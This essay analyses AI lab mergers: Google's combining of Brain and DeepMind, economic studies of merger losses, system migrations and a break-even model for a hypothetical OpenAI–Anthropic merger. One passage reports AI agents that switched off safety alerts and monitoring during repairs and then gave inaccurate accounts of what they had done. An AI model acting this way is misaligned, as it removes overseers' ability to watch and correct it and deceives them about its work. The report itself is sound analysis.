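Google has disclosed little about how it combined the two labs' systems. The hardware was probably the easiest part, because both labs trained their models on TPUs. Both also used JAX, so their researchers did not have to learn a new framework.

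Brain and DeepMind both used JAX but had built different software on top of it. DeepMind's researchers defined their neural networks with a library called Haiku, while Brain had developed Flax. In July 2023, three months after the merger, Google DeepMind began recommending Flax for new projects. It stopped adding major features to Haiku but kept it working for existing projects. The neural network library was only one layer of the training stack, and Google still has thousands of older models to move from TensorFlow to JAX.

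Distance was another difficulty. Dean said that having large teams in London and California, which are eight time zones apart, is "never a recipe for easy collaboration". If both offices work from nine to five, London closes just as California opens, so an engineer in London may have to wait until the next day for an answer from California unless someone works late or starts early.

Google also combined the teams that ran its machine-learning infrastructure. Pichai wrote in 2024 that this allowed "smarter compute allocation", but he did not explain how managers now divide chips between Gemini, smaller experiments and other products.

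Merging Brain and DeepMind ended their competition with each other for chips, but the combined lab still had to compete with Google's paying customers. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (August 2026), Kan, Brookhart and colleagues described a long fight over computing power between Gemini and Google Cloud, which they thought Google Cloud had won. They estimated that more than 20% of the TPUs Google ships between July 2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic, in addition to those Anthropic rents.

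Google has not published how many chips each lab brought, whose training code the first Gemini run used, how long engineers took to reconcile the rest of the code, or how many people from each lab left. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much work the merger added or saved. Dean's memo is also still private, although he said Google should probably release it.

### From first place to a cancelled model

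Bergen and Purnell (2025) report in *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’* that after ChatGPT's launch in 2022, many people thought Google had fallen behind, including one of its own engineers and its former chief executive. Gemini 3 changed that view in November 2025. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that it outperformed all its rivals and that OpenAI declared an internal "code red" in response.

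Google's lead lasted into early 2026. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 57 on the ten-test index, four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and at less than half the cost.

In May 2026 Google announced a more powerful model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July. PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the model was months behind schedule, and Google never released it.

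Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the delays came from neglecting AI's ability to write code. One of them traced the problem to the summer of 2025, when Google was focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. That was several months before Gemini 3 took the lead. A Google spokesperson agreed that the company needed to improve at coding and agents.

Google changed the lab's leadership on 5 August 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis announced that Hassabis would hand over daily operations and become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and nobody received the title of CEO.

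Dean left the same day. *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Dean was founding a company called Discovery Loop with Vinyals and two other senior Google researchers, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat. Alphabet is one of its founding investors. A Google spokesperson said that Hassabis's move and Dean's departure were not connected (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). Noam Shazeer had already left for OpenAI in June. Dean, Vinyals, Shazeer and Kavukcuoglu had led Gemini together and given their joint interview in May, but by mid-August only Kavukcuoglu was still at Google.

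Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first only for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Google said the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Some employees had told Bloomberg that Argon disappointed them in internal tests, but Google said this was inaccurate.

Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to everyone on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Gemini 4 Carbon followed two weeks later, and Kavukcuoglu (2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*) called it Google's strongest model, especially for cybersecurity and long tasks. On 18 November Google introduced Gemini 4 Neon, a cheaper model for complex coding and analysis (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). Artificial Analysis, which runs the index that Gemini had led early in the year, found that Neon scored slightly higher than Carbon and cost about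 17% less per task. Google is close to the front again, but models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two positions on the index in November.

### How much did the merger have to do with it?

Hassabis and Dean say Google had to combine its efforts. Hassabis told Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, that "even someone like Google" lacked the computing power for two frontier projects (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). Both men were defending a decision they had helped to make, but the arithmetic supports their argument, since two half-sized runs produce smaller models than one full-sized run.

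Google now supplies enough TPUs for Anthropic to train and serve frontier models while Google DeepMind develops Gemini. In a sense, Google's chips support two frontier projects again, though one belongs to a customer. This suggests that by 2026 the number of frontier projects Google ran was partly a business decision. It does not prove that Google could have run two of its own in 2023, when it had fewer chips and no such customer paying for them.

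A single project also gives a company fewer chances to get its priorities right. If two separate labs each had a 60% chance of recognising early enough how important coding would be, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would get it right would be 84%. Each would have had less computing power, so its model might still have lost to OpenAI's or Anthropic's. But when Gemini 3.5 Pro failed, Google had no flagship from a second lab to release instead.

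Some employees think the merged lab has lost too much of its independence. Engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, and that the lab had lost some of its identity when Google didn't appoint a new CEO. Google disputes this, saying that the lab will keep its own leadership and research autonomy and that Hassabis and many other leaders will stay in London. Kavukcuoglu's appointment fits both accounts, because he works in California and reports directly to Pichai but has been at DeepMind for more than 13 years. Brain's side didn't clearly win, since Dean and Le, who had come from Brain, were among those who left.

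Employees also described burnout. One engineer who had long worked 60-hour weeks said constant pressure to catch up wears people out. 凤凰网科技's *谷歌旗舰大模型难产背后* (2026) relays an Axios report in which six current and former employees blamed low morale for part of the delay in releasing models. Google denied this. It said fewer of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and more than 90% of people offered AI jobs there had accepted. The employees' account and Google's figures could both be true, because losing a handful of project leaders hardly changes the overall rate at which people leave. Nolan's account relies on only four employees, some of whom may have spoken to Axios too.

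Few of the complaints were mainly about the merger. Some staff left because Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. Others left hoping to get rich at labs that were about to go public. The merger may have made these problems worse by reducing DeepMind's independence, but OpenAI signed a similar deal with the Pentagon without such a merger.

Kan and colleagues mostly blamed Google itself, which they considered bureaucratic, slow and too cautious. They pointed out that DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT, but Google did not allow its release. That criticism fits the evidence fairly well, since the delay happened before the merger. Their forecast was less convincing. In early August they said Google's chances of matching the best models again had "dropped to zero", but less than eight weeks later Google reported that Argon beat GPT-6 Astra on several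 tests.

Google's success in 2025 is just as hard to credit to the merger. Google also had its own chips, a great deal of money, and products that let it test its models on a huge number of people. Its co-founder Sergey Brin had returned to work on AI. Brain or DeepMind might have made an equally good model alone if Google had given it all the computing power and the other lab's best researchers, though that would have amounted to a merger.

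OpenAI and Anthropic also took and lost the lead during these years without merging with anyone, so Google's rise and fall alone can't show which effects came from the merger and which came from its other decisions. At most, the case shows that a merger did not stop two experienced labs from producing a leading model within three years.

### Why this was easier than joining rivals

Brain and DeepMind had belonged to the same company for nine years, so Pichai could combine them without buying either lab or transferring its cloud contracts. He could also decide who ran the merged lab and, a year later, move teams that the first arrangement had left in the wrong place. Two independent companies would have to agree on who held these powers before they merged, or argue about every later change.

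The labs also shared one family of chips and could plan future ones together. Dean told Latent Space that a new TPU takes about two years to reach a data centre and stays in use for several more, so its designers ask researchers what they will need two to six years ahead. If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, they would already have different hardware plans under way, and some of the chips arriving two years later might suit one lab's models better than the other's.

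The researchers had known each other for a long time. Dean visited DeepMind during the acquisition talks, when it had about 55 or 60 people, and asked Kavukcuoglu to show him the code. Vinyals had worked with Dean at Brain before he led projects at DeepMind, and Shazeer had once shared an office with Dean for more than three years. The labs still built separate models despite these contacts, but Gemini's leaders had at least some idea of how the others worked. OpenAI and Anthropic have personal connections too, but theirs exist because OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic as a competitor.

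Neither of Google's labs had a large business that depended on its own models. If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, they would have to keep ChatGPT and Claude working for customers while engineers changed the underlying software. But both companies are headquartered in San Francisco, so they would avoid some of the trouble Google had with offices eight time zones apart.

### Meta and xAI

Meta also combined AI teams in June 2025, placing them under Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new organisation led by Alexandr Wang. It had just bought almost half of Wang's data company, Scale AI. Meta split the organisation into four groups that August and cut about 600 jobs in October. By August 2026, Google's strongest released model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind a model from Meta, the head of Artificial Analysis told Nolan. The comparison slightly favours Meta, because Flash is Google's line of smaller,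 cheaper models. Meta had also relied heavily on hiring researchers from other companies, so its progress is better evidence about building a new team than about joining two complete labs.

SpaceX had no language model of its own when it bought xAI in 2026, so engineers had no second training stack to reconcile and researchers had no rival team to join. The purchase is therefore weak evidence about merging labs, although it shows another way to manage spare chips. Kan and colleagues say that SpaceX and Meta rent out computing power on terms that let them take it back for their own researchers, whereas Google sold TPUs to Anthropic on long contracts. A merged lab could rent out idle chips on SpaceX and Meta's shorter terms while engineers ported its code.

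## How much output do large technology mergers lose?

We cannot tell from Google's history how Brain and DeepMind would have done apart, but economists have compared hundreds of other mergers with similar companies that did not merge. Most of their evidence on research is from drug and biotechnology companies, because scientists there file enough patents for outsiders to follow their careers. In the most detailed study, scientists who stayed after a takeover filed about a quarter fewer patents over the next five years than similar scientists elsewhere. Nearly all of the shortfall came in the first three years, and it was very small among scientists who worked with their new colleagues.

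### What happens to the researchers

That study, Ornaghi and Cassi's *Acquisitions, inventors’ turnover, and innovation* (2026), covers 513 acquisitions of drug companies between 1988 and 2015. The economists matched each inventor at an acquired company with two inventors at companies that had not been acquired. All three had started patenting in the same year and filed the same number of patents in the previous five years, and their employers held similar numbers of patents.

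The table gives the average number of patents per inventor after the takeover, with the comparison group's number second.

| Inventors from acquired companies | First three years | Next two years | All five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who stayed | 2.13 against 3.05 (−30%) | 1.10 against 1.15 (−4%) | 3.23 against 4.20 (−23%) |
| Stayed and worked with the buyer's scientists | 2.94 against 3.29 (−11%) | 1.49 against 1.25 (+19%) | 4.43 against 4.54 (−2%) |
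| Stayed but did not work with them | 1.07 against 2.72 (−61%) | 0.59 against 1.01 (−42%) | 1.66 against 3.73 (−55%) |
| Moved to another company | 0.75 against 2.71 (−72%) | 0.76 against 1.01 (−25%) | 1.51 against 3.72 (−59%) |

Ornaghi and Cassi estimate the five-year loss at 11% for inventors who stayed and about 30% for those who moved. Their percentages are smaller because they divide the missing patents by each inventor's expected output over ten years, including the five years before the takeover, when it could not have affected output.

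Takeovers also led inventors to leave. Those at acquired companies were 12 to 19 percentage points more likely to move to another employer, and about 8 to 18 points more likely to stop patenting. The most productive inventors are normally much less likely than others to stop, but after a takeover that difference disappeared. Some of those who stopped may have retired or become managers, which patent records do not show. In *Do pharmaceutical acquisitions undermine innovation by disrupting human capital*, Ornaghi and Cassi give the example of Glaxo, which bought Wellcome in the 1990s and closed its main British research site, where about 1,500 people worked. Industry observers thought the merged company lost more talent than it had expected.

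People who worked with the buyer's scientists had only a small loss, but they were already more productive before the takeover. They may also have shared a patent with those scientists partly because they filed more patents. If every patent had a 40% chance of including someone from the buyer, an inventor with one patent would have a 40% chance of counting as a collaborator, and an inventor with five would have a 92% chance. Li and Wang (2022), in *Inter-Firm Inventor Collaboration and Path-Breaking Innovation*, studied careers from 1976 to 2019 and also linked joint teams to better results after mergers. Managers should probably encourage such teams, but they cannot expect all the scientists they pair to do as well as those in the table.

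*The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (Verginer, Parisi and colleagues, 2022) followed 15,318 inventors through 1,375 acquisitions between 1990 and 2010 and found a longer-lasting loss. Departures rose by 13.5 percentage points. Patents fell by about 13%, or about 30% when weighted by citations. (The paper reports 13.6% and 35% because it treats changes in logarithms as percentages.) Output stopped falling after about three years but had not recovered after five. The results may differ partly because Ornaghi and Cassi count people as having stayed only if they filed another patent, while Verginer and colleagues also include people who stopped patenting.

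### What happens to the companies

Company-level studies also capture the effect of budget cuts. *How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) compared European drug companies that merged with others estimated to have been about equally likely to merge, given their characteristics. According to Ornaghi and Cassi, the study covered 65 mergers and found that patents fell by 30% and research spending by around 20%. An earlier study by Ornaghi of 27 large mergers found that patents fell by 10% to 20% and research spending by 5% to 10%.

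These figures suggest that much of the loss came from spending less. If a company cuts its budget from 100 to 80 and its patents fall from 100 to 70, it files 12.5% fewer patents per euro spent. A merged AI lab that kept both labs' budgets might therefore lose much less than 30%. This estimate is rough because drug companies' research budgets also pay for clinical trials, which produce few patents.

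Rivals that had not merged also cut back, with their patenting and research spending falling by more than 20% within four years, according to Fierce Pharma's *It's official pharma mergers hurt innovation and not only for dealmakers*. Haucap and colleagues show that weaker competition could explain this, since a company has less reason to hurry when fewer others are developing the same drug. People who want a merger to slow the AI race might see that slowdown as a benefit. But an industry-wide shortage of promising ideas could also have reduced everyone's research and encouraged some companies to merge.

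Mergers can also raise profits without making anyone more productive. Suppose a factory's 100 workers make 1,000 machines a year, and a merger lets the owner raise the price from $10,000 to $11,000. Revenue per worker rises by 10%, though the workers make no more machines. Blonigen and Pierce (2016), in *Evidence for the Effects of Mergers on Market Power and Efficiency*, separated the effects of mergers on productivity from those on markups (prices relative to costs) in American manufacturing between 1997 and 2007. They found no significant gain in productivity, but markups rose by 15% to 50% of the average markup, according to Equitable Growth's *New research on market power and productivity*.

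Other industries have done slightly better. Hess and Wang cite research finding that American power plants became about 2% more efficient within a few years of a takeover. Efficiency is harder to measure at an AI lab than at a power plant, which simply turns fuel into electricity. Higher revenue at a merged lab would be poor evidence that its researchers were working better together.

### How far can these estimates be trusted?

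Companies often merge because their own research is going badly, so comparing output before and after a merger can overstate the loss it caused. Suppose a company's patents would have fallen from 100 to 80 without a merger, but fall to 70 with one. The total drop is 30%, but the merger caused a loss of only 12.5%, from 80 to 70.

Comparing each merged company with a similar one that did not merge reduces this error. Danzon, Epstein and Nicholson did this for drug companies and still found that small firms' research spending grew more slowly after a merger. But researchers can match companies only on what they can observe. If a company sold itself because its best project had secretly failed, the company matched with it would probably be healthier.

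Verginer and colleagues dealt with this by comparing acquired companies with others that were acquired later. Both groups attracted buyers, so they should have more in common. If inventors in the first group go from 4 patents to 3, while those at companies not yet acquired go from 4 to 3.7 over the same period, the estimated effect is (3 − 4) − (3.7 − 4) = −0.7. This works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the takeovers. The researchers found no sign of different trends beforehand, although a sudden failure just before a sale could still bias the estimate. According to ProMarket, Blonigen and Pierce similarly compared acquired factories with others whose owners had announced a sale but not completed it.

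Selection can also happen inside the company, since managers may keep the best scientists and let the others go. Ornaghi and Cassi doubt that this explains much, because the top inventors stopped patenting too. But they often can't tell from their data whether someone left before or after the deal, so they do not claim that takeovers caused all the extra departures.

Patents are a poor measure of research output, especially in a merger of rivals. If two labs are working on the same idea, each may patent its own version. After a merger they might file only one patent, which would halve the count even if they lost no useful knowledge. AI labs also keep many of their best methods secret instead of patenting them. A better measure would be how much computing power they need to train a model of a given quality, but no study of past mergers has anything comparable.

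Evidence from drug launches is more favourable. Al-Chanati (2025), in *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions*, reports that small companies' drugs were more likely to reach the market if a large company bought the developer than if another small company did. Large companies have more money and experience for trials and sales. But the study compares two kinds of buyer, so it does not show that the drugs would have done worse if their developers had stayed independent.

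Individual deals can also differ widely from the average. The fall of about 13% in biotechnology patents has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 17%, but that range shows how uncertain the average is, not how much deals vary. If half of all deals raised output by 20% and the other half cut it by 46%, the average would be a 13% loss. Anyone planning a single merger needs to know what separates the good deals from the bad ones.

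### Coordination or autonomy?

A large company that buys a small technology firm has to connect the two teams to use the firm's work, but reorganising the firm can disrupt the research that made it worth buying. Puranam, Singh and Zollo concluded in *Organizing for Innovation* (2006) that the right structure depends on how far a technology has developed. According to Penn State Smeal's summary, immediate integration slowed the acquired firm's output at first but improved it later. The researchers advised buyers not to end a team's independence while it was exploring most intensively, but they did not recommend gradual integration for its own sake.

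AI labs are always exploring, so a merged lab would never find a perfect moment to combine its teams. It could still combine them at different times. A group halfway through testing a new architecture could finish before joining its counterpart, while the teams that maintain the job schedulers could merge much sooner.

Some teams may not need to combine. *Integrating Acquired Capabilities* (2009) finds that companies have more reason to integrate when the two sides' work is interdependent, and less when they already share enough knowledge to coordinate without integrating. Two groups that build RL tasks could work separately if they agreed on a format and a quality test. The people choosing the architecture, data and chips for one large training run would need to work together, because each choice affects the others.

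*Acquisition Integration and Productivity Losses in the Technical Core* (Paruchuri, Nerkar and Hambrick, 2006) used patent applications to follow 3,933 inventors whose drug companies had been acquired. Integration generally reduced their productivity, and the largest drops were among those who lost the most status and were no longer at the centre of the company's research. If two AI labs each have a head of pretraining and the merged lab needs only one, one of them loses the title. A less senior researcher whom everyone used to consult may lose just as much influence if half of their new colleagues have never heard of them.

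Similar ways of working help merged teams, but it is less clear how similar their skills should be. Kapoor and Lim (2007), in *The impact of acquisitions on the productivity of inventors at semiconductor firms*, found that acquired inventors were less productive than inventors at firms that had stayed independent. They did better if the two firms had similar routines and moderately similar skills, and if the acquired firm was large relative to the buyer. Shared routines make it easier to work together, but people with identical skills have less to teach each other. In biotechnology, inventors who shared the most technical fields with the buyer did best after the takeover, and those who shared few or none became less productive. Bena, Erel and colleagues (2023) found that inventors were more likely to stay if their skills complemented the other company's patents.

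People are also more likely to leave an employer they did not choose. Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used American census data to compare workers who joined a company when it bought their start-up with workers it hired in the usual way. The acquired workers left more often, which Kim attributes to their lack of say in the deal.

### Moving to another company's systems

Studies of inventors do not cover the technical work of joining two companies' systems. A merged AI lab would have to do that work while millions of people used its products, much as banks do when they move customers to a new platform.

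In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' data to a platform supplied by its Spanish owner, Sabadell. Morgan Lewis' *UK financial regulators levy nearly 50 million in fines* (2022) reports that the data transferred successfully, but the platform soon developed faults that disrupted branches, telephone banking, the website and the app. The faults affected a large share of TSB's 5.2 million customers, and some problems lasted until December. Fraudsters took advantage of the confusion. TSB paid £32.7 million in compensation, and regulators fined it another £48.65 million.

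TSB took a large risk by moving most customers at once to a newly built platform. Freshfields describes the project as unprecedented in Britain for its scale and complexity. If the bank had moved 50,000 customers first, the same faults might have affected 1% as many people. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) covers failings that date back to December 2015, more than two years before the move. The regulator later fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620, although individuals are not usually fined for failed software projects.

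LinkedIn avoided that kind of failure by giving up its move to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016 for $27 billion, and in 2019 LinkedIn announced that it would leave its own data centres for Azure. CNBC's *LinkedIn shelved planned move to Microsoft Azure* (2023) reports that LinkedIn's technology chief paused the project in June 2022. He told staff that demand for Azure was growing fast and that Microsoft would use the resources for outside customers. A person familiar with the project gave a more technical reason, saying LinkedIn had tried to keep its own software tools instead of using Azure's existing ones.

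Both reasons could be true, since a difficult migration is easier to abandon when paying customers want the same capacity. LinkedIn had also designed some of its own hardware, including network switches, according to DCD's *LinkedIn pauses plans to close data centers and move to Microsoft Azure*. The company still ran 100 internal applications on Azure. It had passed a billion members by the end of 2023, and it did well on separate systems because its website did not depend on Microsoft's other products. Two labs training one model, however, would depend on each other every day.

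Such a move can take years even when the owner persists. Microsoft bought GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in 2018. CNBC's 2023 report listed GitHub among the businesses that had already moved to Azure, but the move was still under way in 2026. GitHub (2026) reported that Azure handled at most 45% of its main application's traffic in June. Engineers had paused the move for about a month after a stability problem in May, and the company missed its target. In July, GitHub expected to move the main site's remaining traffic out of its own data centres by the end of 2026, eight years after the purchase.

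The Swiss bank UBS had more success with Credit Suisse, which it agreed to buy in March 2023 in a rescue arranged by the government. By March 2026 it had moved about 1.2 million clients to its own systems, according to UBS (2026). It merged the parent banks and the Swiss subsidiaries in summer 2024 and began transferring Swiss clients in 2025. FStech's *UBS completes major Credit Suisse client migration milestone* reports that more than 90% of the affected clients were in Switzerland, so UBS left most of the work until it had gained experience elsewhere. UBS ran more than 80,000 tests and gave branch and call-centre staff over 132,000 hours of training.

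UBS also had an easier technical choice than TSB, because it moved clients to a platform it already used every day. The platform now handles almost 3.1 million payments a day, 25% more than before. By the end of 2025, UBS had reported $10.7 billion in cumulative gross savings from lower annual costs, according to Family Wealth Report, although these came partly from cutting staff. UBS itself says that clients remained satisfied. Even this success took three years, and UBS still had to shut down Credit Suisse's old systems.

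A merged lab could follow UBS's approach for customer accounts, billing and inference. It could move 1% of Claude's users to a new system, compare the answers and error rates they get with everyone else's, and move them back if something went wrong. UBS's experience is less useful for research, because Credit Suisse was close to collapse and there was little doubt about which bank's systems would survive. Engineers at two successful labs would each have good reasons to defend their own systems.

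### Would AI labs meet the conditions for a smaller loss?

A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would meet some of the conditions that reduced losses in other industries.

| Condition | Would the labs meet it? |
|---|---|
| Similar knowledge | Yes, since both train large language models by broadly similar methods |
| Similar routines | Partly, but their software, chips and release rules differ |
| Neither side much smaller than the other | Yes, as each has several thousand staff |
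| Few people lose status | No, if the labs combine into one model programme with one set of leaders |
| Staff choose their employer | Not unless they have a say, and Anthropic's founders had already chosen to leave OpenAI |
| Researchers from both sides work together | Possibly, if managers create joint teams early |
| Enough time to recover | Doubtful, because models improve so quickly |

Time to recover may be the hardest condition for a merged AI lab to meet. A drug company can wait three years for its scientists to recover because a new drug often takes a decade. Anthropic went from its founding to a model as good as GPT-4 in about three years, so a merged lab that worked poorly for that long could fall far behind.

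The drug studies allow a rough estimate of the lost output. Suppose two equal labs would each produce 100 units of research over five years, and one absorbs the other. If an extra 20% of the absorbed lab's researchers leave and the rest produce 23% less, that lab's output falls to 100 × 0.8 × 0.77, or about 62 units. The two labs' combined output would fall by 19%. If everyone who stayed did as well as the scientists who worked with their new colleagues, the combined loss would be 11%, nearly all of it due to departures. If both labs had the original 20% departures and 23% drop in productivity, as they might in a merger of equals, the combined loss would be 38%.

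These figures assume that AI researchers react like drug scientists and that the merged lab does not replace anyone who leaves. AI researchers may be quicker to leave, because rival labs compete hard to hire them. Pooling the two labs' chips would let those who stayed train much larger models, which might give them an advantage the drug scientists did not have.

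## How long would a full merger take to pay off, and would a partial one do?

On rough but plausible assumptions, two labs that merged completely would need 19 to 30 months to make up the progress they lost while combining their work. Labs that only shared research would gain less but also lose less, and might break even within a year. Rival chip makers faced a similar choice in the 1970s and 1980s and mostly kept their best work to themselves.

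### The order of work

Access and security come first, because researchers can't study each other's work until they have accounts and someone has decided who may see the weights. Connecting the two networks too early would make leaks more likely. Suppose each lab has a 10% chance a year of an intruder reaching its weights. If an intruder in either system could reach both labs' weights, each lab's annual chance of a leak would rise to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. The merged lab should bring the weaker system up to the stronger one's standard before connecting them.

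It should be just as careful with AI agents. Huxiu reports that in both of OpenAI's October incidents, an agent wrongly switched off safety alerts and monitoring while helping to repair a system, then gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Integration would involve months of similar repairs, on systems that half the engineers had never seen.

Meanwhile, the people who maintain current training runs and customer services should carry on as before. The merged lab would need something to release before the joint model was ready, so each team would keep improving its existing model with reinforcement learning.

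The labs can start running common tests in the first week, since each can use the other's public models as an ordinary customer. Tests of unreleased models have to wait for secure access. The teams need common tests before they start shared experiments, or they won't agree on whether an idea has worked. Each team would then try the other's best ideas on its own systems, and together they would use the results to design one next-generation model.

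This is one possible timetable, with illustrative dates.

| Work | Months | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Existing runs and customer services | Throughout | Nothing |
| Secure accounts, networks and weights | 1–2 | Nothing |
| Common tests | 1–3 | Secure access, for unreleased models and private tests |
| Cleaning and labelling the joint data | 3–9 | Secure access |
| Shared experiments | 4–7 | Common tests |
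| Choosing the joint model's design, software and chips | 8–9 | Results of the shared experiments |
| Trial runs on small models | 10 | The design and the data |
| Full pretraining run | 11–12 | Successful trial runs and enough of the right chips |

Reinforcement learning and safety testing would follow, so customers might get the joint model around month 15. Google DeepMind released Gemini only eight months after its merger, but that project had a head start.

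The biggest saving from overlapping steps comes from preparing the data during other work. The remaining steps would still take 12 months with overlap, compared with 14 in sequence. Most of them depend on the previous step, so extra staff would not help much. AI agents could speed up the porting, but they could not cut a 52-day run to a week on the same chips.

The end of month 7 is a good time to reconsider a full merger. Each team still has a complete training stack and could train its next model alone, and the shared experiments would have shown how many ideas work on the other lab's systems. After that, people start giving up their old tools and plans, and the merger becomes much harder to reverse.

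### When would the merger break even?

Call the improvement that the labs' best model would normally make in a month "one month of progress". If integration lasts T months and reduces progress by a fraction d, the merged lab ends up d × T months behind where the labs would have been without merging. If it then moves faster than before by a fraction g, it regains g months of progress every month and catches up after another d × T ÷ g months. The total time from merger to break-even is

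T + dT/g = T(1 + d/g)

Suppose T is 12 months and d is 0.3, so the lab falls 3.6 months behind. If g is 0.2, it needs another 18 months to catch up, or 30 in total. If g is 0.5, the total is about 19 months. The table gives the break-even time for other values.

| Integration | g = 0.1 | g = 0.2 | g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months, losing 30% | 24 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| 12 months, losing 30% | 48 months | 30 months | 19 months |
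| 12 months, losing 50% | 72 months | 42 months | 24 months |
| 24 months, losing 30% | 96 months | 60 months | 38 months |

All these inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI labs. A 30% loss lies between the 19% and 38% that the drug-company studies suggested for different kinds of merger. The value of g is even less certain, and if it is zero or negative, the merged lab never catches up.

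### What would a year of slower progress cost?

A lag of 3.6 months matters because AI is improving fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need.

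The merged lab in the example would therefore finish its year of integration one doubling behind. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. If the trend continued for a year, the labs would reach about 270 hours without a merger and 135 hours with one. By month 30, when the merged lab caught up, time horizons would be more than 300 times as long as today's. Extending any trend that far is unwise, but if AI advances at anything like this rate, a merged lab that needs 30 months to catch up might do so too late to influence the models its planners were most worried about.

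The lag may matter less in practice than these numbers suggest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are mostly well-specified software problems, and that it compares AI with people new to a project. AI does worse on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with what AI achieved inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

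The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves, at least on METR's own tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. If real work had a doubling time of 7.2 months, twice METR's, the tasks the merged lab could handle at the end of integration would be 29% shorter than otherwise, instead of 50% shorter.

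### Would one project be faster?

Two equal labs that merged would put twice as much effort behind their best model, but doubling the effort does not normally double the speed of progress. Suppose progress is proportional to effort raised to the power 0.5. Doubling the effort would then make progress 41% faster. If the merger reduced the labs' combined output by 19%, the gain would fall to 27%, and the example merger would break even after about 25 months. With a power of 0.25, the gain would be 13% and breaking even would take 40 months.

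The labs could also gain by learning each other's secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could speed up other developers. Anthropic evidently believes it knows things that would help its rivals. But learning a secret is mostly a one-time gain. With g at 0.2, if the secrets were worth two months of progress, the merged lab would be 1.6 months behind after a year instead of 3.6, and would break even after 20 months instead of 30.

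The benefit of the extra chips is less clear. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that this extra AI labour roughly doubled the speed without hitting a shortage of computing power. That suggests faster progress doesn't require pooled chips, at least for now. But Davidson thinks a shortage could still slow research later, and that some better algorithms may appear only in larger training runs. If so, a merged lab would benefit more from its combined chips.

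Before this acceleration, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered a much larger merger in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They expected that pooling all Western computing power would speed up development, but that bureaucracy and a loss of innovation might cancel the gain. China might also speed up its own work in response. They could not say which effect would be larger. They leaned against a single project mainly because it would concentrate power, not because they expected it to be slow.

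Some readers were more certain. One, apparently the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, argued in the comments on an online version, *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, that centralisation would slow progress massively. He gave the example of nuclear fusion, which had many competing projects in the 1960s. Supporters of the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped reactor, then argued for one very large machine and won most of the government funding for about half a century. He thinks there are probably much better designs that nobody discovered as a result.

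Another commenter replied that fusion needed better magnets and electronics, so the difficulty of the problem may have caused the centralisation rather than the other way round. A third estimated that about half of today's fusion companies use other designs from the 1960s, which supports the claim that researchers neglected promising ideas. AI labs have shown that their shared approach works, so they have less to lose by concentrating on it than fusion researchers did. But the harm from neglecting an alternative might not be visible for years, and the break-even formula would not include it.

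The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, is weak evidence that centralisation helps. As the same critic pointed out, hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before it began. A merger of AI labs would combine projects that already have enormous budgets.

Another objection, raised by one commenter, is that a single project would probably be less well run than the best of several competitors. The commenter listed about 15 kinds of decision that affect a lab's speed, from whom to hire to how to debug a training run. Suppose good management gives a lab a speed of 120 and bad management a speed of 80, and each is equally likely. A single lab would average 100, the faster of two independent labs 110, and the fastest of five almost 119. A merger of two labs would therefore need to gain about 10% from pooling to match the faster of the two. One of the pair, replying for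 Forethought, tentatively agreed that centralisation was more likely to slow progress, but had not thought deeply about how much computing power one project would add.

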